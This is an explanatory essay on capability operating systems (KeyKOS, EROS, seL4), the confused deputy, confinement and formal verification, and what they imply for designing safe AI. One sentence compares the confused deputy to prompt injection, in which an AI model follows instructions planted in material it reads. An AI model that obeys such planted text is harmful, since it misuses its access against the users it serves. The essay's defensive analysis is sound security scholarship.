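# Capability systems and formally verified kernels: why secure designs are rarely adopted, and what that implies for AI

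## What are capabilities and formal proof meant to fix?

An operating system divides a computer's memory, processor and devices among the programs running on it and decides which program may use what. Linux and Windows decide mostly based on who is running the program. Since the 1960s, a smaller line of research has instead pursued systems in which a program can access a file, a device or another program only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. These tokens are called capabilities, and an operating system that relies on them throughout is a capability system. Examples include KeyKOS, which the company Key Logic offered in the 1980s, and the later research system EROS. A third, seL4, also has a computer-checked mathematical proof that its core code meets its specification.

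These systems worked, but mainstream computing kept using other designs. That history is relevant to AI because some researchers hope to build AI systems that are safe by construction, meaning that the design itself rules out specified harms.

### Whose permissions does a program use?

A processor runs code in one of two modes. Code in kernel mode has full control of the hardware, while code in user mode can use the hardware only as the operating system permits. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in kernel mode. When an ordinary program needs to open a file or send data over a network, it makes a request to the kernel, which checks the request and carries it out or refuses it. If the kernel goes wrong, nothing beneath it can stop it. An attacker who gets their own code running in kernel mode can therefore do what they like with the machine, as Gernot Heiser explains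 in *The seL4 Microkernel* (2020). Heiser is the leading advocate of seL4, which his group in Sydney developed.

On a Unix-style system such as Linux, every file has an owner and a group, and a few bits record what the owner, the group's members and everyone else may do with it. Every running program carries the identity of the user who started it, and the kernel compares that identity with the file's settings to decide whether to allow a request. These settings are a compact form of access-control list, a list kept with an object that specifies which users may do what to it. In an example from Henry Levy's textbook *Capability-Based Computer Systems*, a mailbox's list allows Fred and Molly to send messages and Sandy to send and receive them.

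Because such lists name people, every program a person runs, be it a text editor, a game or a tool downloaded this morning, can do everything that person may do, whether it needs to or not. The usual term for this is ambient authority. A program has a permission because of who runs it, and uses it without specifying which permission it is using. Heiser gives the example of Alice, who wants an untrusted program from the internet to process one file and touch nothing else of hers. Linux has no clean way to do that, so people resort to containers and similar workarounds. Saltzer and Schroeder had already described the problem in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial paper that established much of the field's vocabulary. In its second part, *Descriptor-Based Protection Systems*, they observe that a borrowed program can exercise every right its borrower has, so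 the borrower needs some faith in whoever supplied it.

### The confused deputy

Ambient authority can do damage even when nobody has written a malicious program. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which he calls a "nearly true story" with inessential details changed. He says the events happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

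Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the staff on which features of the programming language people used, and wrote them to the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a special permission, the "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, (SYSX)BILL.

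Then some user learned the name (SYSX)BILL and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. It could refuse to write into other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names that begin with SYSX, but the programmer wrote the debugging code before that name existed, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. A special check for (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler each time a new one appeared. Hardy's answer is that the code was correct when it was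 written. It became wrong when the staff granted the licence, and to notice this they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare patched the system by adding a system call that let the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or its user's. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. Meanwhile, the rule for when a program may open a file had grown to include fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

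Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. The term "confused deputy" has come to mean a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate permissions on behalf of a person who lacks them.

A proper access-control list on each file would not have solved the problem, though Hardy leaves this as an exercise for the reader. In *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, the compiler is on the billing file's list because it has to record charges there. The kernel finds that the compiler may write to the file and allows the write, which destroys the billing records. Taking the compiler off that list would protect the billing file but not the statistics file. The compiler must be on the statistics file's list to do its job, and a user can name (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file just as easily. Requiring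 both the compiler and the user to be on the list would stop the compiler from recording statistics, since ordinary users should not be able to write to that file. These lists fail because they record who may write to a file but not on whose behalf the compiler is writing at a given moment.

Capabilities avoid this problem. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for the statistics file and for nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that is to receive it. The compiler uses the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it, even if they know its name, because the compiler no longer turns names into files. A capability both identifies a file and authorises writing to it, whereas the old system used separate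 mechanisms, and the attack exploited the gap between them.

Hardy was describing the thinking behind his own company's product, so readers may want to discount some of his enthusiasm, but his argument holds up without it. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that all mainstream operating systems still use access-control lists and are still open to confused deputies. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI model reads and the model follows them, is much the same problem.

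### What a capability is

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, in a design for a hypothetical operating system, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's book. In *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004), Shapiro reports that they defined a capability as the name of an object paired with a set of access rights. The object may be a file, a stretch of memory, a printer or a running program, and the rights determine what the holder may do with it, such as read it but not change it.

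A capability works only if programs cannot forge it. A program that could edit a capability's bits could change the object it names or the rights it grants, and so give itself access to anything. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a machine that prevents this by attaching an extra bit to every memory location to mark whether it holds a capability. Ordinary instructions always switch that bit off when they write to the location. Another method is to keep all capabilities in lists that only the kernel can modify, while programs refer to them by position ("the third one on my list").

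In the capability systems that Levy describes, a program can pass a capability to a procedure it calls, send one to another user, or give away a copy with fewer rights. Levy also points out that a program in such a system can name only the objects for which it holds capabilities. With access-control lists, a program can name any object in the system, and the kernel then checks whether the program's user may use it.

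Unix users already know something close to this. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks permissions once and returns a small number, a file descriptor, which the program uses from then on to read or write. Shapiro, who designed EROS, counts the descriptor as a capability to a file with read-only or read-write permission. A program can also receive one ready-made. If a user types a command that sends a sorting program's output to a file, the command shell opens the file and hands over the descriptor, and the sorting program never needs the file's name. This is how Hardy wanted his compiler to get its debugging file. The likeness is only partial, because the same sorting program remains free to open any other file its user could open, by name and on the user's authority. (What Linux itself calls "capabilities" is a different and cruder mechanism, which splits up the administrator's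 powers.)

Capabilities had known weaknesses from early on. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a user, Doe, who gives Smith a capability for a file and then remembers that the file contains something confidential. In the simplest design, Doe can revoke the capability only by destroying the file. Smith may also have passed copies to others without Doe's knowledge, and Doe would have to search the whole system to find out who now has access. With an access-control list, Doe could simply remove Smith's name. One remedy they discuss, proposed by Redell, routes each capability through an intermediate object that the owner can destroy. This solves revocation but does little about copying. seL4 capabilities are revocable.

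In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the most effective approach at the time was to confine freely copyable capabilities to the lowest layer of the machine and put access-control lists on top. Hardy took nearly the opposite view, that capabilities had to be the foundation. He wrote that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms had sometimes ended up with more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

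### Least privilege and the trusted computing base

Both camps aimed for the principle of least privilege. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, Saltzer and Schroeder say that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had credited the principle to David J. Edwards of the National Security Agency. It limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also makes the system easier to check, since when some data goes wrong, nobody has to inspect the programs that cannot touch it. Ambient authority conflicts with the principle because it sets a program's permissions according to its user rather than its task.

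A conventional system departs furthest from least privilege in its kernel. Linux runs its file systems, network code and device drivers in kernel mode, some 20 million lines in all. Every line belongs to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. Even if modern code is much better than that, the kernel would still have thousands of bugs.

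A microkernel is a kernel reduced to a few basic mechanisms, with drivers, file systems and other services running as ordinary programs in user mode. A fault in a network driver therefore stays in that driver, unless the driver holds permissions that let it do harm elsewhere. The seL4 microkernel has roughly ten thousand lines of code. Heiser's group reviewed the known Linux compromises rated critical and judged that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% below the critical level. The estimate comes from people who build microkernels and depends on judgement about hypothetical systems, but microkernels would still have an advantage unless it were badly wrong.

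### What a proof adds

A microkernel can still have bugs, and testing is a weak way to find the ones that matter for security. A test runs the program on inputs the tester chose, so it gives no assurance about any others. Saltzer and Schroeder add that flaws which open unwanted access go unnoticed in normal use, because normal users don't try improper routes. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, a statement in logical notation of what the program must do. For a kernel, the central property is functional correctness, which means that the code behaves only in ways its specification allows. People write the proof in a proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean that checks each step. The proof covers every input, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the specification. If the specification let every program read every file, a kernel could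 meet it without keeping any file private.

Whether such a proof is practical depends on the size of the system. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a kernel a thousand times larger than seL4 would take a million times the work to verify as a single piece. Dividing it into modules and verifying them separately would take less work, but the scaling still shows why the first verified kernel was a microkernel. A small trusted computing base also reduces what the proof must assume. If drivers and file systems run outside the kernel, and the kernel enforces their boundaries, the kernel can be proved correct without assuming that they are correct.

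Capabilities and proof guard against different failures. Capabilities limit what a faulty program can reach. With them, a bug in Hardy's compiler could spoil the statistics and whatever file the user had handed over, but not the billing records. This protection depends on the kernel, and an attacker who finds an exploitable fault there can get around every capability in the system. Proof removes faults from the part that enforces the limits, but the limits themselves can still be wrong. A verified kernel that followed Tymshare's rules would still have opened (SYSX)BILL. Heiser reports that every verified kernel apart from seL4 uses access-control lists. EROS used capabilities, and its developers verified the design of its mechanism for confinement, the guarantee that a program can pass information out only through channels it was given. But Shapiro said in 2004 that the implementation was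 unverified and would stay so. KeyKOS used capabilities throughout and had no proof of its code.

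## How did KeyKOS work, and what became of it?

Tymshare's customers shared its computers with firms they had good reason to distrust. Tymshare vice president Ann Hardy recalled in the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Ann Hardy* (2012) that Ford and General Motors were both customers, and that General Motors' divisions also competed with one another. In 1975 the company began developing a new operating system called Gnosis, later renamed KeyKOS. *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (1992), by its developers Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, lists Tymshare's three requirements: more accurate accounting than any system then offered, uninterrupted 24-hour service, and enough security for mutually suspicious customers to use one machine at the same time.

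### Keys, pages and nodes

KeyKOS's developers called their capabilities "keys". The kernel stores data and program code in pages of 4,096 bytes. It stores keys only in nodes, which have sixteen slots that each hold one key. Programs refer to keys by slot number and cannot directly access the bits in a node, so KeyKOS prevents forgery without special memory hardware.

A page key may allow reading and writing or only reading. A node key lets its holder take keys out of a node and put others in, while a "fetch key" only lets the holder take them out. A fetch key can still lead to write access. Suppose a tree of nodes holds a company's records. Someone with a fetch key to the top node could take out a full node key to a lower one and then change everything beneath it.

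*KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes the remedy, a "sense key", which weakens every key fetched through it. Page keys come out read-only, node keys come out as sense keys, and most other keys come out as null keys, which give no access. The holder can browse the whole tree but can't change any of it. Hardy knew of no earlier capability system with a read-only key to an entire structure. Sense keys also helped KeyKOS provide confinement, through programs called factories.

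A segment is a stretch of memory made from a tree of nodes with pages at the ends. One node with keys to sixteen pages makes a segment of 64 kilobytes, and a node with keys to sixteen such nodes makes a segment of one megabyte. A segment can serve as a program's working memory or as a file. Two programs can share a page if both their trees include a key to it, and one of those keys can be read-only.

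### Domains, meters and space banks

A domain is the nearest thing in KeyKOS to a running program. It has sixteen general slots for the keys its program can use, plus some special slots, one of which holds the key to the segment that serves as the program's memory.

A new domain has no ambient authority. Hardy notes that it has no terminal, scheduling priority, or access to its creator's directory unless someone gives it the keys for them.

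Another special slot holds a key to the domain's keeper, a separate program that handles the domain's errors. If the domain tries to run an illegal instruction, the kernel stops it and sends the keeper a message, along with the keys needed to repair, restart or end the domain. Keepers also let KeyKOS run software written for other operating systems. When a Unix program makes a Unix system call, the kernel doesn't recognise the request and passes it to a keeper, which does what Unix would have done.

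Tymshare sold computer time, so the design also had to track its use. A domain can run only while it holds a key to a valid meter. Each meter depends on a superior one, in a chain that ends at a single meter maintained by the kernel. As the domain runs, every meter in its chain records the processor time it uses. A customer could therefore divide its allowance among departments, and each second of use would count against both the department's allowance and the company's. When a meter reaches zero, the domain stops but loses no work, and it can continue once someone adds more time. A meter limits how much time a domain may use but does not guarantee that the time will come promptly or in one stretch.

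Space banks do the same for storage. In an example from Bomberger and colleagues, a department that has bought a megabyte receives a key to a bank with 256 pages. Its programs get pages and nodes from that bank, and the department can set up smaller banks with their own limits. Every new page is filled with zeros, so a program can't learn anything about the page's previous use. When a program returns a page to the bank, every key to that page becomes a null key.

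This lets an owner revoke access by destroying the object. To cut off one holder but keep the object, a KeyKOS owner can instead destroy an intermediate object through which that holder has access, a remedy that Saltzer and Schroeder had discussed. But *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) acknowledges that if two programs can exchange keys, one may already have given the other a second route to the object. Anyone who needs to be sure of revocation generally has to prevent programs from exchanging keys.

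Space banks run as ordinary programs outside the kernel, but the system's security still depends on them. A faulty bank that gave the same page to two programs would let each read the other's data. Rajunas and colleagues therefore counted the banks, the login program and several other services as part of the trusted computing base. These came to about 25,000 lines, on top of 25,000 lines of assembly code in the kernel, so the kernel's size alone leaves out about half of the code that users had to trust.

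### The path of a message

Programs in KeyKOS work together by sending messages, and they can send one only by using a key. Suppose Hardy's compiler, the one that overwrote Tymshare's billing records, runs as a KeyKOS domain, and a customer's program holds a "start key" that lets it send the compiler requests.

The customer's program first builds a message with three parts. The parameter word is a number that by convention identifies the requested operation, in this case "compile". A string of up to 4,096 bytes can carry the compiler options. The third part has room for four keys, and the program supplies three: a read-only key to the source code, a key to the segment that will receive the compiled program, and a key to the segment for debugging output. The program can send only keys that it holds.

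The program then uses the start key in a "call", which means it waits for an answer. The kernel finds the compiler's domain from the key. If the compiler is busy, the caller joins a queue, and its message stays where it is until the compiler is ready. The kernel never stores messages, so it can't run out of room for them.

When the compiler is free, the kernel creates a "resume key", which can wake the caller, and puts it in the fourth place in the message. It copies the message to the compiler, which may accept all or only part of it. The compiler reads the source code and writes its results with the keys it has received, and records its statistics with a key of its own. It then uses the resume key to reply, which wakes the caller. Every copy of the resume key then becomes void, so nobody can send the caller a second, false reply to the same request.

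The message also includes an 8-bit value from the start key, which the key's holder can't alter. The compiler's operators can put one value in customers' keys and another in staff keys, so that the compiler can offer the two groups different services. But the value identifies only the key, so if a staff member gives theirs away, the new holder's requests look the same as staff requests.

The kernel doesn't need the caller's identity at any point in this exchange. It checks only whether the slot holds a suitable key, because whoever handed over the key had already granted permission. The compiler doesn't receive the caller's identity either. According to Rajunas and colleagues, the receiving domain "has no way of knowing who called it", and the only authority it gains is whatever keys the message contains. It can't access the caller's other files.

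The kernel also has no file names. Directories are ordinary programs that match names to keys. Users' identities matter mainly at login, when a program checks a password and connects the terminal to an object set up for that user. After that, access depends on keys.

It was still hard in KeyKOS to find out who had access to a given file, and US Defense Department policy required a record of this. Rajunas and colleagues proposed a security administrator program with a database of all the connections in the system, but in 1986 they had only a prototype of the database.

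### Surviving a power cut

For round-the-clock service, KeyKOS relies on a different mechanism, a single-level store, in which programs work only with memory and all of it is permanent. Most operating systems treat memory as temporary and files as permanent, so programs have to copy data between them. In KeyKOS, the kernel moves pages between main memory and disk without the programs' involvement. The kernel can rebuild all of its own important information from pages and nodes, so a saved copy of every page and node is a copy of the entire system, including programs that are halfway through a task.

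The kernel saves such a copy, called a checkpoint, every few minutes. It pauses all programs while it searches memory for pages that have changed. The pause is short because the kernel writes nothing to disk until the programs are running again. It then writes the changed pages to one of two reserved areas on disk. Once that copy is complete, the kernel switches to the other area for the next checkpoint and gradually moves the saved pages to their permanent places. A power failure during the move does no harm, because the complete copy is still in the reserved area.

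Suppose a program has to change two pages to update a file, and KeyKOS takes a checkpoint after the program has changed only the first. If the system then crashes, KeyKOS restores both the program and the file, and the program goes on to change the second page. A jump in the clock may be the only difference the program can detect. On a conventional system, a crash between the two changes could leave the file damaged.

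Key Logic, which by then owned KeyKOS, demonstrated this at the UNIFORUM trade show in 1990. Its staff unplugged a machine running their version of Unix whenever visitors asked. Bomberger and colleagues write that the system was working again within 30 seconds of the power coming back, with all its windows on the screen as before.

A power failure could still lose some work. Bomberger and colleagues say in one place that it typically loses the last few seconds of typing, and in another that it can lose the last few minutes of work. The second is safer to assume, since checkpoints were minutes apart. Losing a few minutes of payments would be unacceptable to a bank, so KeyKOS also let a program save an individual page immediately.

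Permanent memory also suits a capability system. A Unix file descriptor disappears when the program holding it ends, so the next time it runs, the program must look up the file by name, on its user's authority. A KeyKOS program keeps its keys through a power failure, so it doesn't need a second way to regain access. The disadvantage is that restarting the machine no longer clears up faults, because a program that corrupted its memory before the last checkpoint comes back corrupted.

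### How well did it run?

KeyKOS began running production applications in January 1983, on an IBM 4341 mainframe. In 1992, Bomberger and colleagues reported that it had been in production use for nine years, and that several 4341s had run for more than three years "without a logical interruption of service". This phrase allows for power failures, after which programs resumed from the last checkpoint.

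Key Logic began rewriting the kernel in C in 1988, and by October 1990 a complete version was running on the Omron Luna/88K workstation. This version had about 20,000 lines of C and fewer than 2,000 lines of assembly code, and it could run in 100 kilobytes of memory.

A system made of many small domains needs fast messages. Bomberger and colleagues report that each message took 90 instructions on IBM's System/370 mainframes and up to 500 processor cycles on the family of chips used in the Omron. In 1986, Rajunas and colleagues had reported about 200 instructions on the mainframe. The developers may have sped up the code in between or counted differently.

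The best evidence on overall speed comes from KeyNIX, a version of Unix that one developer built on KeyKOS in six months. Every Unix program under KeyNIX gets its own copy of the code that handles Unix system calls, so a crash in that code stops only that program. Bomberger and colleagues compared KeyNIX with Mach 2.5, the basis of the Unix system that Omron supplied for the same machine.

| Test | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 |
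|---|---|---|
| Look up a program's ID number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second |
| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second |
| Start a process and end it | 64 per second | 10 per second |
| Load a new program into a process | 151 per second | 12 per second |
| Obtain memory and give it back | 2,564 per second | 181 per second |
| Send data to another program and back | 0.588 megabytes per second | 1.05 megabytes per second |
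| Write and read a one-megabyte file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds |

KeyNIX was much faster at starting programs and managing memory, but it took nearly four times as long to open and close a file. The developer had put each file's record in a separate domain, which added four switches between domains to a step that Unix repeats constantly. Bomberger and colleagues conceded this was a mistake. One fix they proposed was to handle all of the file system's directories and file records in a single domain, which would have been faster but given up some of the separation between parts.

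The single-level store explains much of the disk result, because KeyKOS saves file changes to disk at the next checkpoint rather than each time a program writes to a file. Even with a checkpoint running during the test, KeyNIX needed only 4.4 seconds.

The developers made these measurements themselves, on a prototype that had no networking, and said that a serious evaluation would need more careful analysis. Still, the results count against the idea that a system built entirely on capabilities must be slow. KeyNIX was much slower on some operations and much faster on others, and its developers said that someone editing text and running ordinary commands would notice no significant difference.

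Compatibility with Unix weakened security. The Unix code in KeyNIX holds a key to the top of the Unix file system and uses it on behalf of the programs it serves. Those programs request files by name, as on any Unix system, so one of them could still become a confused deputy. KeyKOS could isolate one customer's Unix system from another's, but programs inside each would need rewriting to get the full benefit of keys.

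### From Gnosis to Agorics

At Tymshare, Gnosis ran on IBM 370 mainframes in place of the lower half of VM, an IBM operating system. Customers could keep using the upper half, CMS, and their existing applications. For one customer, which processed credit card payments, Gnosis recorded each transaction immediately at two computer centres in different parts of the country, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ann Hardy* (2016). Hardy also recalled that CMS applications ran at least five times faster on Gnosis than on IBM's software, although she gave no measurements.

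McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft manufacturer, bought Tymshare in 1984. If Ann Hardy's account is right, Gnosis became a separate product mostly because the new owner wanted to get rid of her. She says its executives did not want a woman as a vice president and assigned a man to see her out of the company, and that he encouraged her to take Gnosis and its programmers with her. McDonnell Douglas handed over the rights to the software but no money, and continued to use Gnosis for credit card authorisation.

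The new company, Key Logic, started in 1985 with Ann Hardy as president and renamed the system KeyKOS. The programmers who joined included Norm Hardy, Bill Frantz, Charlie Landau and Alan Bomberger. Ann Hardy met Gene Amdahl by chance at a party, and he provided early funding. He wanted Amdahl mainframes to have an alternative to IBM's operating systems.

Key Logic sold licences to the computer maker Sperry, to ANZ Bank in Australia and to a company in Japan, but it never had many customers. Buyers were wary of getting an operating system from a start-up, and few of them thought they needed the security. Ann Hardy also said that the company once brought in a man to run it, believing this would help, and that he spent a million dollars in six months before the board fired him.

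The National Computer Security Center, a US government body, evaluated KeyKOS during these years. Ann Hardy remembered the result as the highest possible for a system written outside a secure facility. Her recollection is uncertain, because Bomberger and colleagues mention no official rating and say only that a version meeting B3, a high US government security class, could be built.

Sales almost stopped in the downturn that followed, which Ann Hardy dated to 1989 in one interview and 1990 in the other. Customers were also moving from mainframes to personal computers. Key Logic closed in the early 1990s. The 1992 paper already listed an email address at Xanadu, a hypertext company, for more information about KeyKOS.

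Xanadu soon failed as well. In about 1994, Ann Hardy and several former Xanadu staff founded Agorics, where Norm Hardy also worked. Agorics licensed KeyKOS and its patents and said it used the technology in its e-business products. Its larger projects included software for electronic cheques, and the company wound down after delivering it in about 2003. By then Jonathan Shapiro, who had co-written the 1992 paper, had developed EROS, a successor to KeyKOS.

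## What did EROS show, and what became of its successors?

In the 1990s Shapiro, then at the University of Pennsylvania, rebuilt the KeyKOS design as EROS, for ordinary PCs with Pentium processors. *Consistency Management in the EROS Kernel* (Shapiro, Farber and Smith, 1996) describes an entirely new implementation that kept KeyKOS's pages, nodes, space banks and checkpoints but differed in other ways. EROS stands for "Extremely Reliable Operating System", and its developers wanted it to run for years between failures.

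EROS replaced KeyKOS's meters with schedule capabilities, which entitle the programs that hold them to processor time. The developers expected schedule capabilities to be easier to spread across several machines and better suited to real-time work, where tasks have deadlines. They planned EROS as a distributed system, but Shapiro, Smith and Farber still listed secure and efficient distribution as an open question in slides for a 1999 talk.

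The EROS kernel also runs consistency checks to avoid saving a damaged state in a checkpoint, but these checks guard against faults in the kernel, not in applications.

The 1996 report also explains how the kernel can void all capabilities for an object at once, however many exist. Each page or node carries a count of how many times it has been allocated, and each capability for it contains a copy of that count. When someone returns a page to its space bank, the page's count goes up by one. When a program next tries to use an old capability for that page, the kernel finds that the two counts differ and replaces the capability with a null one.

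### EROS against Linux

In *EROS*, Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) tested the common belief that capabilities and a single-level store make a system slow. They compared EROS with Linux using microbenchmarks, which each time one basic operation. The slides give results from a PC with a 400 MHz Pentium II and 192 megabytes of memory.

| Operation | EROS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Make the simplest request to the kernel | 1.6 microseconds | 0.7 microseconds |
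| Handle a page fault | 3.67 microseconds | 67 microseconds |
| Enlarge a program's memory | 20.4 microseconds | 31.7 microseconds |
| Switch between programs | 1.19 microseconds | 1.26 microseconds |
| Create a process | 664 microseconds | 1,920 microseconds |
| Pass a short message through a pipe | 5.66 microseconds | 8.34 microseconds |
| Send a gigabyte through a pipe | 3.56 seconds | 3.85 seconds |

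EROS was faster than Linux on six of the seven tests. Its biggest lead was on page faults, which occur when a program uses memory that the kernel has not yet mapped for it. The Linux figure for page faults comes from an older version, because a temporary bug had slowed them in the version used for the other tests. The pipe results are more impressive than they look, because a pipe, which carries data from one program to another, is itself an ordinary program in EROS. The data therefore has to pass through an extra program, whereas Linux handles pipes inside its kernel.

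EROS took more than twice as long as Linux to handle the simplest request. Its programs make requests by invoking capabilities, and this general mechanism probably takes longer than a plain Linux system call.

EROS was slower than L4, a microkernel designed for speed and from the same family as seL4. A message took 640 processor cycles on EROS and 454 on L4. Shapiro and colleagues list several differences between the two designs that they relate to security. For example, they note that L4 saves only most of the processor's registers during a message, which could leak information, while EROS saves all of them.

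These results are good evidence that capabilities need not make basic operations slow. They are weaker evidence of how fast EROS would have been in everyday use. The developers chose the operations and ran the tests themselves, and the operations they compared were similar rather than identical. None of the seven timings measures how much checkpoints slow the system. Real applications also use operations in different proportions, and KeyNIX had already shown how much one poor design choice could slow a file system made of many small parts. Testing EROS with a web server, for example, would have been hard. In June 1999, Shapiro told Linux developers that it had "minimal applications" and did not yet have TCP/IP, the software a machine needs to use the internet.

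### Giving private data to an untrusted program

Suppose an accountant wants to use a tax program from a firm they don't trust. The program has to read a client's records, so changing the permissions on the records won't help. The accountant needs to know that the program can't pass the records to anyone else. This is the confinement problem. On Linux, the program could send the records over the network.

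KeyKOS solved this with factories, and EROS has a similar mechanism called a constructor. In *The EROS Constructor*, Shapiro (2005) explained it to the developers of GNU Hurd, a project to build a free operating system. A constructor is a trusted system program that creates running copies of one application. The tax firm's installer gets an empty constructor from another system program, the metaconstructor. The installer then gives the constructor every capability that a new copy of the tax program should start with, such as one for its code and one for this year's tax tables. Finally, it seals the constructor so that nobody can add more.

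Before running the program, the accountant's software queries the constructor to find out whether a new copy would hold any capability to the outside world, apart from those the accountant supplies. The constructor can answer at once, even if the firm has disguised what the code does, because it checks only which capabilities the firm installed and doesn't have to analyse the code.

The tax program could leak data through a capability for a network connection or for a file that the firm can read. The tax tables are safe if the capability for them is "weak", EROS's version of KeyKOS's sense key, because the program can't use a weak capability to reach anything it could write to. The check also requires that any second program the tax program can start be confined.

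If the answer is "no", the accountant's software gives the constructor a schedule capability and a space bank. The constructor uses storage from that bank to create the program, then returns a capability for communicating with it. The accountant can now give the program the client's records. The program can calculate the tax and return the result, but it holds no capability for sending the records to the firm. If the answer is "yes", the accountant can withhold the records.

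A dishonest firm could offer a fake constructor that always answers "no". The accountant's software can detect this because the metaconstructor can identify the constructors it made, and every user's account comes with a capability for the genuine metaconstructor. Shapiro conceded that an attacker could defeat the check by getting a user's software to accept both a fake metaconstructor and a fake constructor.

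The protection has limits even when everything is genuine. A confined tax program can't file a return online unless the accountant gives it a capability to do so, and the program might use that capability to leak data. Constructors also don't deal with covert channels, which are routes that nobody intended for communication. For instance, the tax program could signal to another program by alternating between heavy and light use of the processor, which the other program would notice as changes in its own speed. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* leaves covert channels out of its analysis of confinement.

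In *confinement with endogenous verification ??*, a post to the Hurd mailing list, Brunswick (2005) doubted that the check brought any benefit and asked how much EROS used it. Shapiro (2005) replied that the shell, through which users start other programs, made the check all the time. Most other programs did not make it, but nearly all programs in EROS were confined. He said the benefit was hard to measure and its most important part was indirect, because programmers who have to make their programs confinable tend to divide them into well-separated parts, which makes faults easier to contain and the programs easier to test. He also thought developers would not keep to this structure in practice unless something checked it.

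### The case against capabilities

When Shapiro began this work, many researchers believed that no capability system could provide confinement. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces this belief to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. Boebert considered a system with two levels of secrecy, in which a program may read only material at or below its own clearance and write only to material at or above it. The write rule, known as the *-property ("star property"), stops a program that has read secrets from copying them to somewhere less secret.

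Boebert's attack needs two cooperating programs, one cleared for secrets and one not. The uncleared program properly holds a capability to write to an unclassified segment of memory, and it stores a copy of that capability in the segment. The cleared program is allowed to read unclassified material, so it can get the capability from the segment. It then reads a secret and uses that capability to write it into the segment, where the uncleared program can read it. Each step follows the rules for handing out capabilities.

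Miller and colleagues accept the reasoning but reject the assumption that a program can put a capability anywhere it can put data. KeyKOS and EROS store the two separately, so a program that reads a page gets only data. Such a system can let the cleared program read unclassified data without giving it a way to exchange capabilities with the lower level. The attack then fails at its first or second step.

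Boebert's result does apply to systems in which a capability is just a long secret number, like a password, because a program can copy a number anywhere. Amoeba, a distributed research system, used such capabilities. In a 1989 paper, Li Gong assumed that capabilities in general were strings of bits, and cited Boebert as having shown that classic capability systems could not solve the confinement problem. Paul Karger wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems had "a fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", but eight pages later he wrote that KeyKOS solved it with factories.

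In 1997, Dan Wallach and colleagues raised a later version of the objection in a paper on Java security. They argued that two programs that can exchange capabilities can share them without the system's involvement, so any code with a capability must be trusted to look after it. The reply is that a program can only send a capability through another capability. For Alice to give Bob access to Carol, she must already have access to both of them. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". The tax program starts with no connection to its developer and cannot create one by itself.

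This answers the claim that confinement is impossible, but part of the objection still holds. If a program holds both a sensitive capability and a connection to someone untrustworthy, it can pass the capability on, and the kernel won't prevent it. Someone therefore has to set up the program's connections correctly before it receives anything sensitive. After this reply, Fong (2006) still reported the common criticism that nobody can stop a capability from spreading once a program has received it.

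The other long-running complaint was about revocation. Redell had proposed routing access through an intermediate object, and Miller and colleagues point out that this also deals with copies. Suppose Alice gives Bob a capability for a forwarder, which passes his messages on to Carol. Bob can give copies of the capability to others, but every copy leads to the forwarder, so they all stop working when Alice switches it off.

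Alice must plan for this in advance, because a forwarder doesn't help if Bob already has a direct capability for Carol. A forwarder also adds a step each time Bob uses it. Miller and colleagues say that KeyKOS and EROS reduced this overhead by storing where a chain of forwarders led. In lecture notes, Heiser (2002) said there was no data on the overhead when EROS used forwarders to enforce a security policy throughout the system.

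According to Miller and Shapiro, so many theorists reached the wrong answer because formal work on access control had looked only at which program held which permissions, and had assumed that every program was hostile. It therefore did not account for a program like Alice's forwarder, which holds a permission but uses it only in a restricted way.

### What the EROS proof covered

In 2000, Shapiro and Sam Weber published a proof that an EROS constructor's check is correct. The abstract of Shapiro's 2004 talk, *Retrospective on the EROS Secure Operating System*, says the proof shows that the mechanism "uses a correct test of confinement". According to Miller and colleagues, the result is more general, and any capability system that controls data transfer and capability transfer separately can enforce both confinement and the *-property.

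Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1976 that, under some sets of rules for changing permissions, no algorithm can always determine whether a program could ever gain a particular permission. Many people took this to mean that the question could not be answered for any system. Miller and Shapiro say that this is a misreading, and they list EROS's rules among at least three sets for which researchers have shown that the question can be answered.

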